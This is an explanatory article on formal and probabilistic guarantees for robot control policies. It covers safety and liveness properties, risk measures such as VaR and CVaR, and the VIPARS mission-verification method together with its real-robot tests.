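# Guarantees under uncertainty and safety properties for learned control policies

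## What are safety and liveness properties?

A control policy is the rule a robot uses to turn sensor input, such as range readings or camera images, into motor commands. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand. Many now train a neural network instead, so usually nobody can point to the line of code that makes the robot brake. People who want to use the robot still need to know how it will behave. The answer can be a claim about every possible run, such as that the robot never hits anything or that it always eventually reaches its goal. It can also be a claim about frequency, such as that the robot reaches its goal in 98 runs out of 100.

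Claims about every run come in two basic kinds, safety properties and liveness properties. Computer scientists worked out the theory of both between 1977 and 1985, while trying to prove that programs made of several simultaneous processes would work correctly.

### One robot and its loop

*Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems Operating in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, by Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, is about robots that search for weapons of mass destruction. It explores guarantees using a very simple mission, in which a robot repeatedly drives back and forth between points A and B.

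Whether it succeeds depends on much more than the policy. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate the controller (here, the policy) from the plant, which is the physical system under control, and from the environment that acts on it. The environment can also be treated as part of the plant, which for the A-to-B robot then consists of the chassis, the wheels, the floor and whatever stands on the floor. Sensors measure the plant, the policy turns the measurement into a command, actuators such as motors carry out the command, the plant changes, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call this circuit the closed loop. A collision is an event in the loop, so a claim that the robot never collides is a claim about the whole loop. Putting the same policy on a heavier chassis with weaker brakes creates a different loop,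 which may be unsafe.

Real control loops are noisy, so a sensor can give different readings in identical conditions, and the same command to an actuator does not always have the same effect. Two runs with the same policy and starting point can therefore end differently. Lyons and colleagues point out that small errors add up for the A-to-B robot, and after enough trips it may have drifted far from both A and B.

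A trace records one run as a sequence of states $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$. Each state holds everything relevant about the loop at one instant: the robot's position and speed, its battery charge, where the obstacles are, and any memory the policy keeps. The theory treats every trace as infinite, so if the robot parks at B and switches itself off, its last state repeats forever.

### Lamport's distinction, and an exact version of it

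Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the two terms. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traced the pair to Robert Floyd's 1967 work, which showed how to prove that an ordinary program gives the right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Few of Lamport's programs were supposed to stop, so he needed something more general. The A-to-B robot is also meant to keep shuttling rather than stop.

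A robot needs both safety and liveness properties. If it never leaves its starting point, it will never run into anything, but it will also never reach its destination. Similarly, Lamport (2025) notes in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

"Something bad" and "something good" are too vague to prove theorems about. Lamport gave a formal definition of safety in 1984. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave one for liveness and a slightly more general one for safety. It defines a property as the set of acceptable traces. A system satisfies the property if all its traces belong to that set.

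Write $S^*$ for the finite sequences of states, $S^\omega$ for the infinite ones, and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a trace $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if and only if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words: whenever a trace breaks the rule, it has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation could put things right. Alpern and Schneider call such a stretch irremediable. A liveness property is one for which no finite stretch is ever irremediable:

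$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies $P$.

"Never touch an obstacle" is a safety property, because once the robot touches an obstacle, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually arrive at B" is a liveness property, because however long the robot has taken, it might still arrive on the next step. "Keep visiting B forever" is also a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider note that a bad thing has to happen at an identifiable point in the trace, whereas a good thing can consist of infinitely many separate events, such as these visits to B.

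"Arrive at B within 100 seconds" is formally a safety property, because once 100 seconds have passed with the robot still short of B, nothing it does later can help. People tend to misclassify such requirements because they sound like demands for progress. Lyons and colleagues list a deadline (so many trips by time *t*) under liveness, but they list "read the radiation sensor at 10 Hz or higher" under safety, although that amounts to a long string of small deadlines. By the formal definition, both are safety properties. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives reaching a goal within 100 seconds as an example of a safety property. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that "eventually" is a classic case of liveness, while "soon" behaves much more like safety because time can be relied on to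 keep moving.

The reclassification matters in practice because we can observe a robot only for a finite time. No finite observation can refute a claim that something will eventually happen, but if the claim includes a deadline, observing the robot until then can refute it. In the 2025 book, Lamport explains why liveness is still worth proving. He concedes that it is useless in theory, because a program that eventually finishes might take a billion years. But he says that in practice it is often much easier to prove that a program finishes than to prove that it finishes in time, and a program that never finishes cannot finish in time.

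In the definition of liveness, the continuation $\beta$ can be any sequence of states, even a physically impossible one. A robot lying upside down at the bottom of a stairwell still has a continuation in which it arrives at B. So for an observer who assumes nothing about the plant, no finite run refutes a liveness property. An engineer can reasonably conclude that the robot will not arrive, but that conclusion depends on knowledge of robots and stairs as well as on the trace.

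### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "reach B, avoiding obstacles until then". It is not a safety property because a robot that circles forever without hitting anything violates it, even though at every moment the robot could still go on to satisfy it. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing the robot does later can make up for a collision on the way.

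Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, however mixed, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their argument uses topology, but the idea fits in a paragraph, and Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, give the construction in a compact form:

$$P = \bar{P} \cap (P \cup \neg\bar{P}).$$

The closure of $P$, written $\bar{P}$, is the set of traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in $P$. It contains $P$, and it is a safety property because any trace outside it has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a trace in $P$, so every other trace with that prefix is also outside it. The set $P \cup \neg\bar{P}$, which consists of the traces that are in $P$ or outside the closure, is a liveness property because every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in the set. If some extension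 of the prefix is in $P$, that extension is in the set. If none is, every extension is outside the closure and therefore in the set. Any trace in both $\bar{P}$ and $P \cup \neg\bar{P}$ must be in $P$, and both sets contain $P$, so their intersection is exactly $P$.

For the robot, if no obstacle stands at B itself, the closure of "reach B, avoiding obstacles until then" is "no collision before arrival at B". This includes the traces in which the robot wanders forever without touching anything. The liveness half becomes "the robot eventually either reaches B or hits something". That would be an odd instruction to give a robot, but it is correct, because the safety half rules out a collision before B and so the robot can satisfy both halves only by reaching B. The liveness half is not unique. The simpler "eventually reach B" works just as well, and Alpern and Schneider use it when they split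 requirements of this form.

The same paper proves that, given at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, so being an intersection is not remarkable in itself. The split into safety and liveness is useful because the safety half is the closure $\bar{P}$. A finite run is irremediable for $P$ exactly when it is irremediable for $\bar{P}$, so the safety half captures every violation that can be detected from a finite run. In the remaining violations, every finite prefix of the run could still be extended to a run that satisfies $P$.

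### Invariants, and quantities that run out

The other reason to separate safety from liveness properties is that people prove them in different ways. Suppose the robot drives down a corridor with some stationary boxes. Its hand-written policy is to advance 5 cm if the range sensor reads 20 cm or more, and otherwise to stay put. The sensor can be off by up to 10 cm in either direction. The motors can be off by up to 1 cm when the robot advances, but have no error when it stays put.

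If the gap between the robot and the next box starts at 4 cm or more, it never falls below 4 cm. The robot advances only when the sensor reads at least 20 cm, which means the true gap is at least 10 cm. It then moves at most 6 cm, so at least 4 cm remains. When the robot stays put, the gap does not change. A condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every possible step is called an inductive invariant. Checking those two things proves that the condition always holds, even when there are infinitely many possible runs of any length.

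Finding the right invariant can be hard. If the robot had momentum, "not touching a box" would fail the second check, because it would be true a millimetre before impact at full speed and false an instant later. The proof would need a stronger invariant, such as "the gap is larger than the stopping distance". Properties that refer to the past or to a clock need extra variables in the state, and Lamport asserts in a 1977 paper that any safety property becomes an invariant once such variables are added. For the 100-second deadline, the natural variable to add is the time, and a suitable invariant is that the distance left never exceeds what the robot is sure to cover in the time left.

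None of this shows that the robot will eventually reach B, with no deadline, because a robot that stands still also keeps its 4 cm gap. We can show it by finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot keep falling forever. Here that quantity is the distance to B. Suppose B is a line across the corridor 10 metres ahead, and there is always at least 30 cm of clear floor in front of the robot until it crosses that line. Then the sensor always reads at least 20 cm, so the robot advances at least 4 cm with every step and reaches B after at most 250 steps.

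The quantity must take its values in a well-founded ordering, meaning one in which values cannot decrease forever. The standard example is a count of whole steps left. Shrinking alone is not enough, because a robot that covers half of the remaining distance at each step keeps getting closer but never arrives. If the robot can start at any distance from B, it still always arrives when such a count decreases at every step, but no single time limit covers every start.

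The argument that the robot arrives also relied on an invariant, the 30 cm of clear floor. Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that this is true in general, at least for properties that a deterministic Büchi automaton (a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences) can recognise. Proving liveness requires both invariants and a decreasing quantity, whereas proving safety never requires a decreasing quantity. If a box blocks the whole corridor, the robot stops in front of it and stays there, so the safety property holds but the liveness property fails because the robot never reaches B.

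Both proofs covered all runs, and neither used probabilities. The sensor error was given only as a range, up to 10 cm, so an absurd run in which the sensor errs by the full 10 cm every time counts as much as an ordinary one. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe the choice between modelling uncertainty as an arbitrary pick within limits and modelling it as a random draw from a distribution. Their definition of verification uses the arbitrary pick and requires the system to behave correctly for every initial state and every input, so a single bad run makes the claim false, however unlikely that run is.

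This standard is demanding, and some kinds of noise make it impossible to meet. If the sensor overestimates by 50 cm once in a million readings, then some run of the robot ends in a collision, and "never touches a box" is false of the robot, even if it would work for years without an accident. An engineer wants to describe such a robot with a probability, but a success rate is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it is not true or false of any single trace.

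### A policy that nobody can read

Both proofs also depended on one line of the policy: advance if the reading is 20 cm or more, otherwise stay put. An evaluator who receives a trained network in a sealed computer has no such line to work from. Such a policy is usually called a black box. The evaluator can run it in chosen situations and record the commands and the resulting traces, but has no access to its code, weights or training. Corso and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By their definition, a large network can be a black box even to people who have its weights.

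The loop either satisfies a property or does not, even when the policy is a black box. But with a black-box policy, the evaluator loses the part of the proof that covered every case at once. Checking that each step of the loop preserves the 4 cm gap requires knowing what the policy would do for every reading it might receive, and running the policy shows this for only one reading at a time.

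## What does a guarantee under uncertainty say?

Anyone who wants to establish a guarantee for a robot must first decide what to guarantee. In their paper on the A-to-B robot, presented at a workshop in March 2012, Lyons and colleagues argued that a useful guarantee in a noisy world looks quite different from the safety and liveness guarantees of ordinary software verification. They start with a robot that faces no uncertainty, then add one source of uncertainty at a time.

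### From yes or no to an average

At the start the program is deterministic, the motors carry out every command exactly, the sensors are always right and the environment holds no surprises. Every run is then the same run. Will the robot complete *n* trips from A to B by time *t*? Either it always will or it never will, so a yes or no tells the mission designer everything. (Finding out which can still be hard if the program or the environment is complicated.)

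Next, Lyons and colleagues make the terrain uncertain. Patches of difficult ground slow the robot down, and the number it encounters varies from run to run. The robot makes its *n* trips by time *t* in some runs and not in others. The claim that it does so in every run would be false whether the robot were late in one run in a thousand or in all of them.

One solution is to use the expected value, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probabilities. The designer can ask whether the expected number of trips in time *t* is *n*, or whether the expected time for *n* trips is *t*. Both questions still have yes-or-no answers, so the designer can think about performance as before.

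The paper offers these questions as alternatives, but they can have different answers. Suppose every trip takes 1 minute in half of the runs and 3 minutes in the other half. Six trips then take either 6 or 18 minutes, an average of 12. But in 12 minutes the robot makes either 12 or 4 trips, an average of 8 rather than 6.

An average also doesn't show how much the runs differ. This robot never takes exactly 12 minutes to make its six trips, and if the designer needs them done in 12 minutes, half of the runs fail. If there is any chance that the robot gets stuck for good, the expected time is infinite.

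So the designer may prefer to ask how likely the robot is to complete *n* trips by time *t*. Lyons and colleagues interpret this as the percentage of a very large number of runs in which the robot succeeds. They call it "performance confidence", but statisticians use "confidence" for something else, so "success probability" is a clearer name. The designer now has to interpret a probability, which is sometimes worth the trouble. When the options are few and the stakes are high, it can be reasonable to send a robot that will probably fail, and whoever sends it will want to know its chance of success.

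### How often, and how badly

Noisy sensors and motors make the robot drift, so the goal becomes being within a distance *r* of B after *n* trips. Expected values can be even more misleading here. A robot that stops 5 m to the left of B in half of its runs and 5 m to the right in the other half has an expected location exactly at B, but it never stops near B. A much better description is its probability of stopping within 1 m of B, which is zero.

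But a success probability leaves out how badly the robot fails in the remaining runs. Lyons and colleagues consider sensors and actuators that break down completely, which can leave the robot stuck far from its goal. They compare two curves showing where a robot might end up. Under both, it is likely to stop within *r* of B, but the failures are mostly near misses under one curve and mostly severe under the other. The full distribution of outcomes shows this difference, and a designer can compute any of the other figures from it. However, it is harder to understand and to write into a contract than a single number. A distributional guarantee is any statement about the probabilities of outcomes over many runs, from one success probability to the whole curve.

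Tests of learned policies show the difference between the frequency and the severity of failures. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, measured the margin by which simulated robot arms met or missed their goals. When the task was to put a chocolate pudding in a basket, a neural network named VLA-Adapter succeeded in 46 of 50 runs, and another, OpenVLA, in 26. The success rate counts all of OpenVLA's failures equally, but one left the pudding 14.9 mm short of the criterion, and another left it 448.5 mm short because OpenVLA put a juice carton in the basket instead.

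A success rate also depends on where the threshold for success is set. When a policy named π0.5 had to put two mugs on two plates, it was scored as failing 5 of 50 runs. Each of the five missed the threshold by less than 4 mm with both mugs resting on their plates, so by any ordinary reading of the task the policy succeeded every time. Success rates are still useful, though. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark that adds many finer measures, concludes that binary success alone is an incomplete measure, but success rate separated the policies it compared better than any other metric.

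### Two robots with the same success rate

Two hypothetical robots, Near and Far, succeed if they stop within 0.5 m of B. Both succeed in 90% of runs, stopping 0.2 m from B each time. In the other 10%, Near stops 0.6 m from B and Far stops 10 m from it.

The mean miss is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ m for Near and $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.18$ m for Far. The means would differ whatever the misses in the successful runs, because Near's is at most 0.51 m and Far's is at least 1 m. But the mean describes Far poorly, because a robot that stopped 1.18 m from B every time would have the same mean, yet it would never succeed and never miss by 10 m.

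Two measures from finance describe the bad end of a distribution. Let $Z$ be the cost of a run, here the distance by which the robot misses B, and let $\alpha$ be a small share of runs, such as 10%. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost in the worst $\alpha$ share of runs:

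$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)\,d\tau = \min_{s}\left(s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[\max(Z - s, 0)]\right).$$

Some authors label both measures by the remaining share, so one paper's CVaR at 0.9 can be another's CVaR at 0.1.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 90% | 90% |
| Mean miss | 0.24 m | 1.18 m |
| VaR, 10% level | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
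| VaR, 5% level | 0.6 m | 10 m |
| CVaR, 10% level | 0.6 m | 10 m |
| CVaR, 20% level | 0.4 m | 5.1 m |

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) gives the common description of CVaR, the mean cost of the runs that exceed VaR, only for distributions without a jump at the VaR. The distributions for Near and Far consist entirely of jumps. At the 5% level, none of Near's runs exceeds its VaR of 0.6 m, so there are no runs to average, but the formula above still gives a CVaR of 0.6 m. At the 20% level, the worst fifth of Far's runs consists of all its failures and an equal number of successes, so its CVaR is halfway between 10 m and 0.2 m.

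Neither the success probability nor the VaR at the 10% level distinguishes the robots, because "the VaR at the 10% level is at most 0.5 m" means the same as "the robot stops within 0.5 m in at least 90% of runs". The VaR at the 5% level differs, but only because the cut-off falls among the failures. If Far missed by 10 m in 4% of runs and by 0.6 m in another 6%, its VaR at the 5% level would be 0.6 m, the same as Near's, but its CVaR at that level would be 8.12 m.

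CVaR is never lower than VaR (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024, *Risk-Aware Robotics*), so a limit on CVaR also guarantees a minimum probability of success. If the CVaR at the 10% level is at most 1 m, the robot stops within 1 m of B in at least 90% of runs. Near meets that limit, but Far does not.

### Choosing a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, asked which of these numbers a robot or regulator should use. They found both the average and the worst case unsatisfactory. Few passengers would be reassured to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average, and a car that must avoid crashing even in the worst case could not drive at all.

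To find something in between, they imagined an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover whatever the robot might cost. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They then proposed six axioms for setting it:

- A robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit (monotonicity).
- A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount (translation invariance).
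- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit (positive homogeneity).
- Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits (subadditivity).
- They need exactly that sum if their costs always rise and fall together (comonotone additivity).
- Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit (law invariance).

Some popular measures, such as the mean plus the variance, break these rules. For example, one controller might have costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely circumstances, and a second might have costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same circumstances. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first controller and about 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimises this measure therefore picks the second, even though its cost is higher in one circumstance and the same in the other three.

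VaR is also a poor measure of risk. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR would select the controller with a 20% chance of a ten-billion cost.

The axiom that VaR breaks is subadditivity, which this example does not involve. Suppose instead that each of two robots independently has an 8% chance of an accident costing €1,000. At the 10% level, the VaR of each robot alone is zero, but the VaR of the pair is €1,000, because the chance of at least one accident is about 15%.

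The mean, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six axioms, and every measure that does so is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. CVaR equals the mean at the 100% level and approaches the worst case as the level shrinks, so these measures can give Far any value from 1.18 m to 10 m. *RCSP* (2026), on robot navigation, uses a level in the middle because a planner that looked only at the worst simulated future would base its decision on a single freak simulation.

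Majumdar and Pavone also had doubts about subadditivity. It makes sense for two robots that can work separately, but its meaning is less clear for a humanoid that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target at the same time.

CVaR can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose the mean miss in the worst half of runs must not exceed 10 cm, and the robot goes through one of two doors with equal chance. Behind the left door it always misses by 10 cm. Behind the right door it misses by 20 cm in a quarter of runs and stops exactly on target in the rest. Behind either door, the worst half of runs has a mean miss of 10 cm, which is within the limit. But calculated before the robot goes through a door, the mean is 12.5 cm, which exceeds the limit. Majumdar and Pavone remedy this by applying the risk measure one step at a time, working back from the end. This gives 10 cm here, but they concede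 that the result is harder to interpret.

Later authors have mostly been less strict. Wang and Chapman think that the right measure depends on the application. Variance may suit a car's distance from its planned path, but it is wrong for floods, because water below the average level does no harm. They also warn that computing a policy that minimises CVaR can be slow. In one simulated stormwater system it took 136 hours, compared with 10 minutes for exponential utility, an older measure. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, keeps only the monotonicity requirement and lets each rule of the road have its own risk measure and limit. This allows VaR again but still excludes the mean plus the variance.

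Shapiro and Li (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. They show that a tiny change to a distribution can shift CVaR by any amount, and that the same holds for a class of measures that satisfy the first four axioms and law invariance. Suppose Near's log also includes a 10 km miss in one run out of a thousand. At the 5% level, its VaR stays at 0.6 m, while its CVaR rises from 0.6 m to about 200 m.

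This is a fault if the 10 km is a logging error, because the error makes the CVaR worthless. But if the robot really drove off for 10 km, people should want to know. VaR can also change sharply. At the 10% level, the cut-off lies exactly between Far's successes and its failures, so one extra failure in a thousand runs raises VaR from 0.2 m to 10 m.

None of these measures can correct for a badly chosen cost. A 10 m miss that ends on an empty lawn may do less harm than a 0.6 m miss that ends in a glass door, which is a good reason to express costs in money, as Majumdar and Pavone insist. Some failures also don't vary in severity. If B is a narrow ledge and every miss of more than 0.5 m destroys the robot, Near and Far are equally bad, and the designer needs only the success probability. CVaR adds nothing in that case, because with a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, it is just $\min(p/\alpha,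 1)$, where $p$ is the probability of failure.

### When the program itself makes random choices

The last source of uncertainty that Lyons and colleagues consider is the robot's own program. Their example is Monte Carlo localisation, in which the robot keeps many random guesses about where it is and favours those that fit its sensor readings. Because the guesses are random, two runs can differ even if the terrain and all the noise are identical.

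This makes the guarantee harder to verify but, according to the paper, does not change its form. The designer still wants to know whether the robot gets to B, how often, how late and how far off. A better localisation algorithm improves those numbers. The guarantee is about the robot and its surroundings, so it is expressed in quantities such as position and time. The program's internal variables matter only through their effect on these quantities.

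The same reasoning covers a trained network. A guarantee means the same thing whether the policy is ten lines of code, a randomised algorithm or a network in a sealed computer. This holds for "the robot stops within 0.5 m of B in at least 90% of runs, and its mean miss in the worst 10% is at most 1 m", and for a safety property such as "never touches a box". Mensah and Kress-Gazit could score several very different networks against the same goals because they computed every margin from the simulated positions of the robot and the objects.

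Checking whether such a guarantee is true may take much more information. The verification software that Lyons and colleagues were building needs the robot's program and models of the sensors, the robot and the environment as inputs.

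## How is such a guarantee computed when the controller's code is known?

*Designing Autonomous Robot Missions with Performance Guarantees* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2012) introduced the notation behind that software, a process algebra named PARS (Process Algebra for Robot Schemas). The group called the software VIPARS (Verification in PARS) and extended it until 2017. Given a criterion such as "an 80% chance of reaching B within 1,000 seconds", VIPARS uses the program and the models to calculate whether the robot will meet it, without running the robot.

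The policy here is a program that a designer built in MissionLab, a graphical toolkit. The designer draws a diagram of behaviours, such as "go to this point", and connects them with triggers, such as "arrived". VIPARS can therefore inspect the whole policy.

### Why not list every state?

The usual way to check a program automatically is model checking, in which a computer explores every state the program can reach. Each variable multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values it can take. Checking a robot's program also requires variables for its surroundings. If the robot can be anywhere in a 60 m by 20 m area, and we record its position to 10 cm and its heading to one degree, it already has $600 \times 200 \times 360$, or about 43 million, possible states. Two such robots together have about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$. Lyons and colleagues decided to avoid listing states.

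Probabilistic model checking applies the same idea to systems that involve chance, and PRISM is one of its main tools. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe its logic, in which $P_{\ge 0.8}[F^{\le 10}\, goal]$ means that the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever choices it makes. In their example, a robot on a grid tries to move east, succeeding with probability 0.6 and otherwise staying put. If the goal is one square to the east, the robot's chance of reaching it within two steps is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$. PRISM does this kind of arithmetic for every state of a finite model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of Bluetooth with more than $10^{10}$ states. They also describe a variant that estimates the answers by simulating many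 runs. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2013), in *A Software Tool for the Design of Critical Robot Missions*, object that PRISM attaches probabilities to separate events. That suits a door that may be open or shut, but the location of an obstacle calls for a probability spread over a region. A fine grid can approximate the spread, but it requires many more states.

### From two loops to one formula

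VIPARS first translates the robot's program into PARS, a process algebra. A process algebra is a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages, with rules for rewriting them. In PARS, "P ; Q" means P followed by Q, and "P | Q" means both at once. The robot and its surroundings are also modeled as processes, which the designer is meant to pick from a library of ready-made models rather than write.

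In *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues give a simple example of a robot driving to a goal. The controller is a loop that reads the robot's position, stops if the robot is at the goal, and otherwise sends a velocity proportional to the distance left. The environment is another loop that reports the position with sensor error, waits a short time $\Delta t$, receives the velocity, adds motor error and moves the robot.

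The next step merges the loops into one. Programs that run in parallel can usually interleave their operations in a huge number of ways, but these loops have to wait for each other's messages, which restricts the order. An algorithm called SysGen matches each message sent with the operation that receives it. If one loop sends two messages per pass and the other receives only one, SysGen includes two passes of the second loop for each pass of the first. One pass through the merged loop is called the "system period". If the messages cannot be matched, there is no system period and the method stops.

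A second algorithm, FloGen, then works out what one pass does to each variable. Whenever a process uses a value that arrived in a message, FloGen traces it back to the expression that produced it and substitutes that expression. For the robot driving to its goal, this gives

$$f(r) = r + \bigl[\,s\bigl(g - (r + e_2)\bigr) + e_1\,\bigr]\,\Delta t,$$

where $r$ is the robot's position, $g$ is the goal, $e_2$ is the sensor error, $e_1$ is the motor error, and $s$ turns a distance into a velocity. Lyons and colleagues call $f$ the flow function. Applying it once gives the position after one pass, and applying it $n$ times gives the position after $n$ passes.

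### From one run to all runs

For any particular errors, the flow function describes only one run. To cover all runs, VIPARS treats the position as a random variable with a normal distribution (a bell curve) and applies the formula to the whole distribution. Adding two independent normal variables is easy because their means and variances each add.

However, the two quantities in this formula are not independent, because the velocity depends on the position. Suppose that the sensor and motors are perfect, the robot's starting position has a standard deviation of 1 m, and the robot covers half of the remaining distance in each pass. A robot that starts 1 m further ahead then drives half a metre less, so the standard deviation falls to 0.5 m. Treating the two quantities as independent gives $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 1.12 m. The formula that Lyons and colleagues published makes this assumption,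 so it can overstate the spread for a robot that corrects its own errors. This matters less for a robot that estimates its position only by counting wheel turns, because it cannot detect most of its errors and so cannot correct them.

Obstacles also make a single bell curve inaccurate. A robot that drifts as it passes a sharp corner either catches on it or gets past, but a single curve covering both outcomes would put some of the probability in between, where the robot never ends up. VIPARS therefore uses a weighted mixture of bell curves. When one of them meets a wall, or an "if" in the program, VIPARS splits it into a part for each outcome.

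The number of curves can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* (2017), Lyons, Arkin and colleagues limited this growth by keeping at most 10 curves and discarding those with the lowest weights. This saves time, but the discarded curves represent unlikely outcomes, and a rare accident would be one of them.

Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2013), in *Getting it Right the First time*, turned the flow functions into a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it at the next time step. The flow functions supply both the arrows and their probabilities. VIPARS then "filters" forward, calculating the distribution at each step from the one before. At each step it also calculates the probability that the criterion holds and adds this to a running total. The mission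 passes if the total reaches the threshold, such as 80%, before time runs out, and fails otherwise. In both cases the designer also gets the distribution of the robot's position.

### What the running total assumes

Adding up probabilities in this way gives the right answer only if no run counts twice. In the grid example, the second term included a factor of 0.4, the chance that the robot had not already arrived. The formula given by Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2015), in *Performance Verification for Behavior-based Robot Missions*, has no such factor. In simplified notation, it is

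$$P(\text{success by step } k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(\text{criterion holds at step } j).$$

Suppose the robot parks at B at step 10 in half of its runs and never gets there in the other half. The criterion "the robot is at B" holds with probability 0.5 at step 10 and again at step 11, so the sum reaches 1, although the true probability of success is 0.5. The sum would be correct if VIPARS removed each run from the distribution as soon as it succeeded, so that every step added only new arrivals. The controller stops at the goal, but the formula does not remove the successful runs.

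Without it, the total can be too high but never too low. An overestimate is dangerous for a criterion such as arriving at B, because VIPARS might approve a robot that fails too often, but it is conservative for a collision, because it overstates the risk.

The safety criterion in the 2015 paper requires two robots to be more than a certain distance apart with probability at least 80% at every moment of the mission. Robots can meet this criterion and still come too close at some point in every run. Suppose they come too close in one fifth of the runs at one moment, in a different fifth at the next, and so on for five moments. They are far enough apart in 80% of runs at each moment, but no run is safe throughout. PRISM's logic can express the stronger requirement that the robots keep their distance throughout at least 80% of runs, because its probabilities apply to whole runs. The designer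 would write $P_{\ge 0.8}[G^{\le k}\, apart]$, where $G$ means "always".

### Predictions tested on a real robot

Even a correct calculation can give wrong predictions if its models are inaccurate, so Lyons and colleagues tested their predictions on a Pioneer 3-AT, a four-wheeled robot that turns by driving the wheels on its two sides at different speeds. They first measured how far it strayed when driving up to 10 m on a laboratory floor and used the results to set the errors in the model.

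Lyons and colleagues then took separate measurements at three speeds for each of two distances, 10 m and 14 m. In all six cases, the predicted average stopping point was within 6 cm of the measured one. This is good evidence for the motion model, especially as 14 m was further than any calibration drive. But a success probability also depends on how widely the runs scatter around the average, which this comparison tests less directly.

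The 2015 paper tested two complete missions. In the first, the robot drove up a ramp, through a loading dock, along a hallway about 40 m long and round a corner into a room. It had to pass through five waypoints using only dead reckoning (estimating its position from its own movements), with obstacle avoidance switched off. VIPARS gave the robot a probability of success at each waypoint, and the product of the five was the prediction for the whole mission:

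$$0.91 \times 0.99 \times 0.81 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.715.$$

In the second mission, the robot had 60 seconds to find a red bucket in a room of about 10 m by 12 m. It wandered until its camera detected the bucket, then drove towards it. The model for this mission included the walls, the camera and a laser scanner. Lyons and colleagues moved the bucket between trials so that its positions covered the room evenly.

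| | Waypoint mission | Search mission |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 71.5% | 85% |
| Observed successes | 28 of 40 (70%) | 88 of 106 (83%) |
| Exact 95% interval for the true rate | about 53% to 83% | about 75% to 90% |
| Highest prediction that would have passed the test | about 80% | about 88% |

There were too few runs to show that the predictions were as close as they look. The exact interval, a standard calculation for counts of successes, gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the data. For the waypoint mission, 28 successes in 40 runs would also have been compatible with a VIPARS prediction of 55% or 82%.

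Lyons and colleagues' test was even more lenient towards low predictions, because it checked only whether the robot had done significantly worse than predicted. A prediction of 30% would also have passed. The test could also easily miss a fairly large error in the other direction. If the robot's true success rate had been 60%, the rounded prediction of 72% would still have passed in about 44% of such experiments. Lyons and colleagues describe their result as emphatically failing to reject the prediction, but that is much weaker than confirming it.

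The places where the robot failed provide some further evidence. VIPARS gave the lowest probability, 81%, to the third waypoint, at the far end of the long hallway, and most of the real failures happened near there. However, the simulated robot failed by drifting away from the waypoint, while the real one usually got stuck at the corner. Drift probably explains both, but because the model for this mission contained no walls, moving the corner could have changed the real success rate without changing the prediction.

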